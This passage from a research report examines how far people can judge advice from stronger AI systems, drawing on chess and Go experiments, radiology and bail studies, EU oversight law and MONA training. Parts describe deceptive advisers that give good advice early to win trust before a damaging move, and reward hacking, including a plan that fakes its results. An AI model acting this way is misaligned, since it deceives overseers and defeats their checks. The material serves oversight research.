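Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the puzzles were independent and equally difficult, this difference would be a little over twice its standard error, so luck in individual puzzles is unlikely to explain it. But puzzles on the same idea resemble each other, so the result is less certain than that.

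A more serious problem is that no other grandmasters did the same puzzles without the lessons. The second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned from the first set that answers tended to be quiet or surprising moves, and looked for such moves without learning any particular idea. When Schut and colleagues trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on one idea with lessons on random positions. They could have done the same with people by showing a second group random AlphaZero moves.

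A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have scored nothing, so the test measured agreement with the program more directly than quality of play.

One example suggests that a player learned something specific. In the first round, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. After seeing this, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained the weakness it provoked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea in the first round and two of four in the last.

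Another idea involved gaining space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this idea before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards, after considering a reply by Black that AlphaZero didn't evaluate as a threat. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players in the last round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose something else. They suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better, just as a familiar solution can keep players from finding a better one.

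*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The four players' results make this likely, but they don't show how well the teaching works or how long the lessons last.

### Explanations that have to hold elsewhere

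The grandmasters had to work out each idea from examples. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to state such ideas in words and test whether each statement applies to other positions.

Each explanation is a motif, a rule that is either true or false of a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". For each of 100 chess positions, Stockfish plays several continuations after the best move and after a weaker one. A good motif should be true in the positions that keep the advantage and false in the others.

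A motif can pass this test without explaining why the better move works. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two sets perfectly but was irrelevant to the move's success. Press and Golubev therefore add positions reached after the best move, where the player has since made a weak move and lost the advantage. The pawn is still on d6 in these positions, so the motif wrongly predicts an advantage.

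A language model sees four good and four bad positions and proposes a motif. The researchers test the motif on 24 unseen positions, of which eight are good, eight are bad and eight are ones where the advantage disappeared. The motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three kinds, so a motif that is right in all eight good positions and seven of the bad ones scores zero if it is wrong in all eight where the advantage disappeared.

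When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. They then had each model build a collection of general motifs, and kept those that occurred more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. They used this method, which they call BinProp, to choose the most relevant motifs for each move, and the average scores rose to between 0.17 and 0.30. The best results in Go were about 0.31.

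These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for each test position would average about 0.35, because random answers would rarely be wrong for a whole group, whereas a motif often is, since the same feature tends to persist through a continuation. The comparison shows that the motifs seldom tracked the advantage reliably.

Fifteen titled players compared explanations with and without BinProp, not knowing which was which. They preferred the ones with BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time.

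Press and Golubev acknowledge that even a motif that passes the test may have nothing to do with how the engine chose its move. It could still help a player, who needs to know what to look for in the next position more than what happened inside the program.

### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, to test how much a decade of learning from programs had helped. He lost the first on 17 July, won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points, and won the third on 21 July by 11.5.

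In the second game KataGo opened with one of the long corner sequences that became popular after AlphaGo, in which a single mistake can do serious damage. Shin Jinseo played more than 50 moves of it without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and by the end a quarter of the board was settled. He seems to have relied on the kind of memory that the critic of the opening studies described, and it helped him because it left KataGo less room to complicate the game.

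His most important decision came later, at move 102, when he cut a large central white group in two, although he had planned to avoid fighting and, by KataGo's calculations, a fight lowered his chance of winning. He said afterwards that he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. The newspaper credits the move with securing his advantage. He could not have found it from a memorised sequence, though the win doesn't prove that the cut was better than the safer alternative.

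The Korea Times reports that Shin Jinseo's handicap in the third game gave him an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. KataGo recovered about 7 points in that game, and about 14 in the second if Shin began it with a similar lead. On even terms he would very probably have lost both games by a clear margin, though we can't simply subtract the handicap from the result, because players who are ahead often give up points for safety.

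The 99% estimate is for a game in which both sides play like KataGo, so it doesn't describe his real chances either. He lost the first game from a similar starting advantage.

Before the match, many experts thought that even one win would be a success, and some analysts suggested that a human might need a six-stone handicap. They seem to have overestimated the gap, at least for a player who had spent months studying this opponent. But three games are too few to estimate the gap well. A player who wins only a third of such games would win at least two of the three about a quarter of the time.

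Park Jungsang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, said that without ten years of learning from AI, it would have been difficult to win even with three stones. Nobody can check this directly, because no top player from before 2016 has played today's KataGo with a handicap. Shin Jinseo was more cautious, saying he still couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones. He thought its weakness was that it didn't take desperate risks when behind. A program that set traps for a human opponent might therefore be harder to beat at the same handicap.

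## Experiments on whether players can tell good machine advice from bad

An experiment can test how well a player decides, move by move, whether to follow a program's advice during a game only if some of the advice is bad. The experimenter can then count how often she rejects bad moves and how often she rejects good ones. Values for these two rates had to be invented earlier in this report to calculate how strongly a player's objection suggests that a move is bad. Hardly any experiment with a game has this design, though several come close.

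### Advice with reasons

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had 60 novices play chess endings against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played nine games from positions they could win in fewer than five moves. Any help came only in the middle three games and depended on the novice's group. One group got no help, and a second saw the best move highlighted. Two more groups saw the highlighted move with a written reason for it. For one of these groups, the reasons came only from the terms in Stockfish's evaluation, such as the danger to a king. The other group was also told when a move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate.

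In the games without help, the group that had been given the fullest reasons won significantly more often than both the group that never got help and the group that saw only highlighted moves. But those reasons included alerts when checkmate was near, so the novices may have learned little more than to look for it. Highlighting alone made no significant difference, although an average of 15 people per group is too few to rule out a modest effect. Professional Go players likewise seem to have learned more from Leela Zero's analysis than from AlphaGo's moves.

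Das and Chernova's hints always showed the best move, so players never had a good reason to reject one. The same is true of the puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which teach two basic ways of attacking pieces. That experiment adds a useful control by giving some players real explanations, some none, and some placebic ones, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information. If some of the advice were bad, the same control could show whether players evaluate the reasons or are just reassured by being given some.

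In an online experiment reported in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022), people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI adviser less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts and may be overrated for novices.

However, players who trust a program less don't necessarily judge its moves better. Suppose a novice rejects 5% of a program's moves and an expert rejects 30%, and each rejects good and bad moves at the same rate. The expert catches six times as many errors, but she also rejects six times as many good moves. If 2% of the program's moves are wrong, 2% of each player's rejections are correct. The expert's knowledge helps her tell good advice from bad only if she rejects bad moves at a higher rate than good ones.

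### Deception Chess

Users of the forum LessWrong tried an experiment that included bad advice, based on a suggestion by Yudkowsky. In Deception Chess, a weak player faces a program that would normally beat them and gets advice from three stronger players in a group chat. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The organiser arranged two games, each with a three-hour limit.

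| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | rated roughly 800 to 900 | new to chess |
| Advisers | roughly 1500 to 1600 | roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | a program, perhaps 1200 to 1300 | a weaker program, officially 1400 but probably lower |
| Result | the player won | the player lost |

The player won the first game. If the ratings are about right, he would normally have scored about 9% against this opponent, so the advice probably helped. But he won without identifying the honest adviser, and at the end he gave one of the deceivers a 70% probability of being honest.

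On move 17 the player made his first serious mistake, a pawn advance that a deceiver had suggested. The honest adviser didn't see what was wrong with it. On move 21 the honest adviser recommended an ambitious queen move. A deceiver argued that the queen could get trapped and that the suggestion was probably a plot. He followed the deceiver, and engine analysis later showed that the deceiver's quieter move was the best one available. On move 30 the honest adviser found a sacrifice that led to a simple win, but it looked suspicious and the player chose something else. He won anyway, helped by several blunders from the program.

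Move 22 decided the second game. A deceiver urged the player to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. The player took the rook, and White took his queen. He could have checked for this by looking one move ahead, but the group was running out of time. Afterwards he said he had been sure the adviser who suggested the capture was lying. He may have become sure only after losing his queen. But even a player who has spotted a liar still has to judge the moves, because liars sometimes recommend good ones.

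The organiser noticed that with a beginner, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They argued from general principles instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to show why his suggestions were better. This suggests that honest advice becomes harder to recognise as the skill gap widens, but two games with different players and opponents aren't enough to establish it, and there were no games without advisers for comparison.

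The advisers were club-level players, and the honest one made mistakes that a superhuman program would not. One forum user proposed a quicker test in which the player makes one choice in a position where strong players agree on the answer. Researchers could repeat this hundreds of times and count both kinds of error. Another user proposed leaving out deception and having people choose between the moves of two engines of different strength. A person might prefer the weaker engine because its moves match their own choices more often.

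### When good advice earns trust

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player gets advice from a superhuman chess adviser. The adviser is either friendly or deceptive, and the player knows only the probability of each. Deceptive advisers are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

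Miller and colleagues propose an experiment but report no games. They would train the advisers and the player together, train the opponent separately by having it play against itself, and then let people take the player's place. The player could have to choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to a recommended one. This would show whether the advice changed her mind, which is impossible to tell when she might have played the recommended move anyway.

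It uses some simpler games to work out when advice is worth following. Suppose there is a prize behind one of $N$ doors and the adviser knows which. With probability $p$ the adviser is friendly and points to the right door, and otherwise it points to a wrong one. The recommended door is a better choice than any other if

$$p > \frac{1-p}{N-1}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{1}{N}$$

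With ten doors and a 20% chance that the adviser is friendly, the recommended door wins 20% of the time and each of the others about 9%. A player with no better information should therefore follow the adviser, even though it is probably lying. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position may be in a similar situation.

In another game, the player opens two doors in turn and gets advice before each choice. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. A friendly adviser can earn the player's trust by pointing to the large prize first. A deceptive adviser gains nothing by doing the same, because afterwards it could at most make the player miss the small prize.

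If the game also has a trap that works only when the player opens it second, and that does more harm than the great prize is worth, a deceptive adviser will give away the prize to be trusted about the second door. Good advice in the first round then no longer proves that the adviser is honest.

Chess seems closer to the version with the trap, because one bad move can undo twenty good ones. For this reason, the deceivers in the first Deception Chess game gave mostly good advice early on. But Miller and colleagues point out that a player who gets enough good advice may reach a position she can win on her own.

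A deceptive adviser may not have to lie often. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measures, apparently with simulated games, how much White gains by secretly using a strong engine for a few well-chosen moves. One such move raises White's average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.91. A few bad moves at the right moments could presumably do similar damage, but the adviser would also have to persuade the player to make them.

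Friendly advisers have a problem too, because the best move may look wrong to the player. Miller and colleagues suggest that a friendly adviser may need to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong. The honest adviser in the first Deception Chess game similarly wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about moves like the suspicious sacrifice. But if an adviser recommends only moves that the player already likes, her approval is weak evidence that she can judge unfamiliar ones.

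### Human or computer?

Chess commentators often call a strange but strong move a "computer move". In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested whether players can recognise a computer from its play. Twenty-four players each played eight blitz games, two against each of four opponents: a person, Maia, a weakened version of Stockfish, and Stockfish at full strength. Every opponent took exactly ten seconds per move, so players could not identify the computers by their speed.

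NDpatzer reports in *Can you tell a human opponent from a machine?*, a blog post about the experiment, that the players averaged about 1550 on Lichess, the human opponent was rated 1136 there, and the researchers set Maia to about 1100. The players were therefore rated about 400 points above these two opponents on average, but far below full-strength Stockfish.

Players usually recognised full-strength Stockfish as a machine but often mistook Maia for a person. They were about equally confident in their guesses about all four opponents. Some took a blunder as evidence that the human opponent was a program set to play badly, while others took one as evidence that Maia was human.

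The weakened Stockfish made the moves that players most often called strange. This fits McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's earlier finding that limiting Stockfish's search doesn't make it play much like a human. It also means that strangeness is a poor sign of a strong move, at least when the opponent might be a weakened program.

Recognising a machine's style is different from recognising a correct move. A player could identify full-strength Stockfish because it never blundered and she lost badly, without understanding any of its moves. A grandmaster might correctly approve of every move in a game without being able to tell who played it. The experiment also used a single human opponent, so the results may partly reflect that person's style.

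### Human-engine teams

In 1998 Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which players may consult engines during the game. Freestyle chess later allowed teams of people and engines. In both, people had to decide during real games when to follow a machine's advice.

Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish two ways in which such a team can be better. If $P(H)$, $P(A)$ and $P(H+A)$ are the results of the human alone, the engine alone and the team, then

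$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\,P(A)\}$$

Comparing the team's score with the person's score alone measures how much the engine helps the person. Comparing it with the score of the team's better member measures how much the team gains over that member playing alone. Suppose that against the same opponents a person scores 10%, an engine 80% and the two together 70%. The team scores 60 points more than the person alone, but 10 points less than the engine alone.

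In the early years, people could plausibly improve on the engines' play, because engines were good at tactics but weaker at long-term planning. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi, Kasparov later wrote that skill in handling several engines could make up for being a weaker chess player.

A person can add strength by choosing between engines' moves, even without being able to find good moves alone. Suppose that in ten positions of a game, exactly one of two engines is wrong, and each engine is wrong in five of them. A person who picks the right engine 70% of the time makes three errors, two fewer than either engine. As engines improve, there are fewer such positions, and the remaining errors are probably harder to see.

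Ciancarini and Pareschi also report a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, who compared human, human-engine and engine-only tournaments. When strong engines were involved, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill in choosing and configuring engines became important. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when an engine is far stronger than its human partner, the partner has many more chances to spoil the engine's moves than to improve them.

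This is good evidence that chess judgement became less valuable to a team, but it doesn't show that people stopped contributing, since choosing and tuning the engine is also a contribution. It also doesn't show when teams lost their advantage over engines playing alone. Finding that out would require many games played by the same engine with and without a human partner.

Even then, the effect would be hard to detect. Miller and colleagues report that 72 of the 100 games AlphaZero played against Stockfish in 2017 were drawn. A person who corrected a small error in such a game would often not change the result. Only seven of the 84 groups of recent chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed examine whether people and programs complement each other in this way.

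### Hearing two programs argue

Players might judge a stronger program's advice better if a second program argued against it. Miller and colleagues suggest having a friendly and a deceptive adviser debate their recommendations in front of the player. This closely resembles an earlier proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei to supervise AI through debate.

Suppose one program recommends sacrificing a knight and another recommends retreating it. The first shows a five-move sequence that wins the enemy queen. The second must then identify where the sequence fails, and it proposes that the enemy king move into the corner on the third move. The first must now show how to win the queen anyway. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 590 trillion ways to play five moves by each side, but the judge needs to follow only the disputed line and check whether it wins the queen.

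No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can tell good machine advice from bad when judging chess moves. The closest evidence comes from language models judging stronger language models on other tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with advice from a single model. Weak judges did slightly better with the single adviser than with a debate when the adviser argued for the right answer, but much worse when it argued for the wrong one.

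Which method gives more correct verdicts therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a judge is 3 percentage points less accurate with a debate when the adviser is right, and 20 points more accurate when the adviser is wrong. Debate then gives more correct verdicts only if the adviser is wrong more than 13% of the time. A superhuman chess program is presumably wrong less often than that. Debate could still be worthwhile, because accepting a serious error usually does more harm than rejecting a good move.

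*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives some reason for optimism about larger gaps in ability. In its debates between language models, the side trying to keep the judge from being misled did better as its general ability increased, but the side trying to mislead the judge did not. However, the analysis assumes that both debaters try to win.

Even debaters who do so may both miss the decisive point. Two copies of KataGo arguing about a threatened ring of stones, for example, would probably both overlook the danger. Debate also works poorly for a move like AlphaGo's move 37, whose value may become clear only 50 or 100 moves later. The programs could play the game out, but the judge would then be relying on the result of a rollout rather than on the arguments.

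### Checking a program for contradictions

A judge can sometimes show that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of chess positions that must have the same value but that a program evaluates differently.

One way to create such a pair is to swap the colours and turn the board around, as in this invented example.

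| | Original position | Mirrored position |
|---|---|---|
| White | king g1, rook d1, pawns a4, f2, g2, h2 | king g1, rook b1, pawns f2, g2, h2 |
| Black | king g8, rook b8, pawns f7, g7, h7 | king g8, rook d8, pawns a5, f7, g7, h7 |
| To move | White | Black |
| Program's evaluation for the player to move | 80% | 50% |

The player to move has the same pieces and the same options in both positions, so the true value $v$ must be the same. If $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the two evaluations, then

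$$|f(x)-v| + |f(x')-v| \;\ge\; |f(x)-f(x')|$$

The evaluations differ by 30 percentage points, so at least one must be wrong by 15 points or more. The check doesn't show which one, or whether the program's move is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues ran four checks of this kind on Leela, which searched 400 positions for each evaluation. Leela's scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in expected score.

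| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the colours | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others. Its positions were artificial, and Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference among Leela's evaluations of several versions of each board, which gave more chances to find an inconsistency.

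The check on recommended moves is probably the most useful for a player. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A best move can't make a position worse, so one of the two estimates had to be wrong.

In a case like this, the player can find out which estimate is wrong by making the recommended move on an analysis board, letting the program search again, and looking at the reply it now predicts. If that reply leads to checkmate, she can follow the moves even if she would never have found them herself.

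Such large contradictions are rare, and a deeper search makes them rarer. When Fluri and colleagues had Leela search eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search. The researchers also used a program to look for boards on which Leela contradicts itself, which found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish also failed some of the checks.

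A program can also be consistently wrong. If a Go position contains a threatened ring, swapping the colours leaves the ring threatened, and KataGo would probably misjudge both positions in the same way. Playing its recommended move might not expose the error either, since KataGo tends not to predict the attack on the ring. Fluri and colleagues stress that a program can pass their checks and still have errors.

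The checks ran automatically, so the results don't show how much they would help a human judge. An experiment could test this by asking players to accept or reject a mix of good and bad engine moves, and letting half of them make each move on the board and see the program's new evaluation. If those players rejected more of the bad moves than the others did, without rejecting more of the good ones, the check would have improved their judgement.

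## Human checks on AI decisions outside games

Doctors, judges and security staff also have to decide whether to accept an AI system's recommendations, and their mistakes can do far more harm than losing a game. The evidence from chess and Go only partly applies to them, because their work differs from games in ways that affect how much to trust a person's objection to the AI.

### What games have and other work lacks

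Everyone watching AlphaGo play Go knew it was trying to win, so when it played move 37, either the commentators had missed something or AlphaGo had chosen badly. Outside games, an AI may also choose well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that earns rewards for reducing visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cabinets. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers would not want.

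The main reason for deferring to a stronger program is weaker if the program might have the wrong goal. In Arbital's thought experiment, an unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent. An overseer whose aims differ from the AI's is partly in the opponent's position, so the AI's skill should not reassure her.

Games also end in a result that both sides accept, and tablebases give the exact answer for some positions. A doctor may never learn the right answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most chest diseases have no definitive test. Where a test exists, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation.

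An analyst can take a chess game back to the disputed move and try the alternative, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether he would have come back to court. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 7 of them fail to return. The failure rate among those released is 10%, but nobody knows what it would have been among the other 30. If an algorithm would have released 15 of those 30, nobody can tell from the court's records whether it would have been right.

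AlphaGo's win against Lee Sedol showed that it was the stronger player. The only evidence of a medical program's ability may be its score on past cases, which covers one part of a doctor's job. The doctor may also have information that the program lacks, whereas both sides in chess and Go see the whole board. For example, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray can be pus, other fluid or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. A program given only the image can't take the patient's cough into account.

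Security work also involves an opponent. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that nature doesn't try to deceive scientists, but that people in business, cybersecurity and war try to deceive each other. A program that guards a computer network is in a similar position to KataGo facing an attacker that looks for threatened rings. The program's good record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how it will do against one that looks for its weaknesses.

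Outside games, an expert may know things the AI doesn't, and the AI may be pursuing the wrong goal. Both make an expert's objection more credible than it would be in Go. But experts who rarely learn the right answer have little chance to find out which of their objections were mistaken. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, their first impressions should therefore be less trustworthy than a chess player's.

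### Radiologists with a more accurate program

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well experts use advice from a program that is better than most of them. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist saw some X-rays alone, some with the program's predictions, some with the patient's history and some with both. The program, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave the probability that the patient had each condition.

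The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it would give a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. An ideal combination of the program's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

Seeing the program's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although they did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved 18% closer to the program's. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so it evidently gave them useful information that the program lacked.

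The average combines opposite effects. The predictions helped when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that the patient was healthy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. If $q$ is a radiologist's probability before seeing the prediction and $p$ is her probability afterwards, then

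$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $E$ is the strength of the evidence in the program's prediction. A radiologist who combined the two perfectly would have $b$ and $d$ equal to 1, and her $E$ would include only what the program added to her own reading. The best fit had $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. It also had radiologists calculate $E$ as if the program's evidence were independent of their own, although both had looked at the same X-ray.

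So radiologists give the program's evidence too little weight and count some of their own evidence twice. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the probability at 10% for this patient, and the program puts it at 40%. Because 40% is well above 15%, she treats it as new evidence of disease and, according to the fitted formula, raises her estimate to 17%. But the program's prediction may be based on a shadow that she has already seen and explained from the patient's history. In that case it adds nothing, and she should have stayed at 10%.

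These results depend on the researchers' standard for a correct answer, which was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who saw both the image and the patient's history. The standard is independent of the radiologists and the program being tested, but it is still expert opinion. If the program had noticed a real sign of disease that no specialist recognises, the researchers would have counted this as an error. A panel of Go professionals might similarly have graded move 37 as a mistake in 2016. Agarwal and colleagues argue that patients would probably still benefit from diagnoses closer to a consensus of leading specialists, and their results held up when they built the standard in several other ways. The program dates from 2019, so current ones may be considerably better.

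The researchers also calculated who should decide each case, given the program's prediction. If missing a case of airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) costs less than $100, the program should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Compared with leaving every case to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate policy reduced the cost of errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the prediction, so better training might change the recommendation. The study did not test the policy in a hospital, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew why they had received a case.

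### When people are the stronger party

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that performance was half a standard deviation better.

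| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Advice from a stronger AI therefore helped people, but when they could overrule it, the final decisions were usually worse than the AI's own. Ciancarini and Pareschi's distinction between doing better than the person alone and doing better than the stronger partner alone matters here as much as it does for human-engine chess teams.

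One group of experiments varied the task but kept the interface, the kind of participant and the AI's accuracy the same. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

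People can have some ability to spot an AI's errors and still lower accuracy by overruling it. Suppose that the participants overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews. To bring its 73 correct answers down to 69, they must have been right 8 times and wrong 12 times. If they had picked the 20 reviews at random, they would have been right only 5 or 6 times.

How skilled the expert must be depends on the kind of decision. By the rule given earlier, even doubtful objections can be worth acting on when overruling a right choice does little harm, as is often the case in chess. In a yes-or-no decision, overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. If both kinds of error are equally serious, an expert's objections are worth acting on only if they are right more than half the time.

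Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the radiologists' choices that they typically treated a missed condition as about twice as bad as a false alarm. Given that weighting, a radiologist should change the program's "healthy" to "follow up" if her objection has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. She should cancel a follow-up that the program recommended only if that chance is more than two in three.

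The experiments in the meta-analysis don't settle how experts would do with today's systems, because the AI programs date from 2023 or earlier and some participants were students or online workers. The results also varied widely between experiments. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for attempts to improve human checks this way.

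### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail decisions provide evidence from real work. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a score predicting how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, and sometimes a recommendation as well.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who override an algorithm's pretrial recommendations. Their data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

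*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Greiner and Imai, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which judges received a risk assessment in some cases but not others. The assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made them less accurate. So it is still disputed whether algorithms decide bail better than judges do, whereas their superiority in chess is easy to establish. The studies used different methods, and an algorithm that predicts well in one court may do badly in another.

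Judges may also follow a recommendation without agreeing with it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of some decisions for judges. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits another crime.

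*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often apparently did little good. The judges seem to have been responding to public scrutiny, and a commentator judging AlphaGo's moves faces no equivalent pressure.

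Some overrides may also reflect different values. In poker and Diplomacy, some players object to moves because they have a different attitude to risk. Similarly, a judge may care more than the algorithm's designers did about keeping people out of jail. A study that grades overrides by how well they predict misconduct will count such an override as a mistake.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in court decisions and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This is compatible with Albright's result if borderline cases are a small share of all cases.

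*Triage Score* (2026) tries to compare judges and algorithms more fairly than earlier work by using a randomised trial in Utah in which the researchers could see all the information the judges had. A judge's apparently poor decision is therefore less likely to have rested on something missing from the data. Even so, a person whom a judge orders released may stay in jail on other charges.

### What European law asks of an overseer

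Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including certain systems for courts, policing and hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

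Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 gives overseers the power to overrule a system but doesn't require evidence that they overrule it in the right cases. They are also meant to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Yet the radiologists gave the program's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so warning them only about automation bias might make their diagnoses worse. Besides improving accuracy, the rule is meant to limit the damage when a system fails badly, and someone who can stop the system can do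 that even if her ordinary overrides do slightly more harm than good.

### Training an AI only on steps people approve

People can also exercise control earlier, while an AI is learning. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. Usually it learns to maximise the reward for the current step plus all later rewards, with later ones often counting for less:

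$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A chess program learns to give up a pawn for an attack ten moves later, and an AI can learn in the same way to prepare a trick that pays off ten steps later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step separately, by

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The AI can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer expects their steps to be useful. It gains nothing from later results that the overseer didn't foresee.

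An invented two-step example shows what this removes. Under ordinary training, the AI's total reward is the overseer's approval of the first step plus the undiscounted reward for the second.

| First step | Approval | Later reward | Total under ordinary training | Reward under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Strange plan that really works | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
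| Strange plan that fakes its results | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

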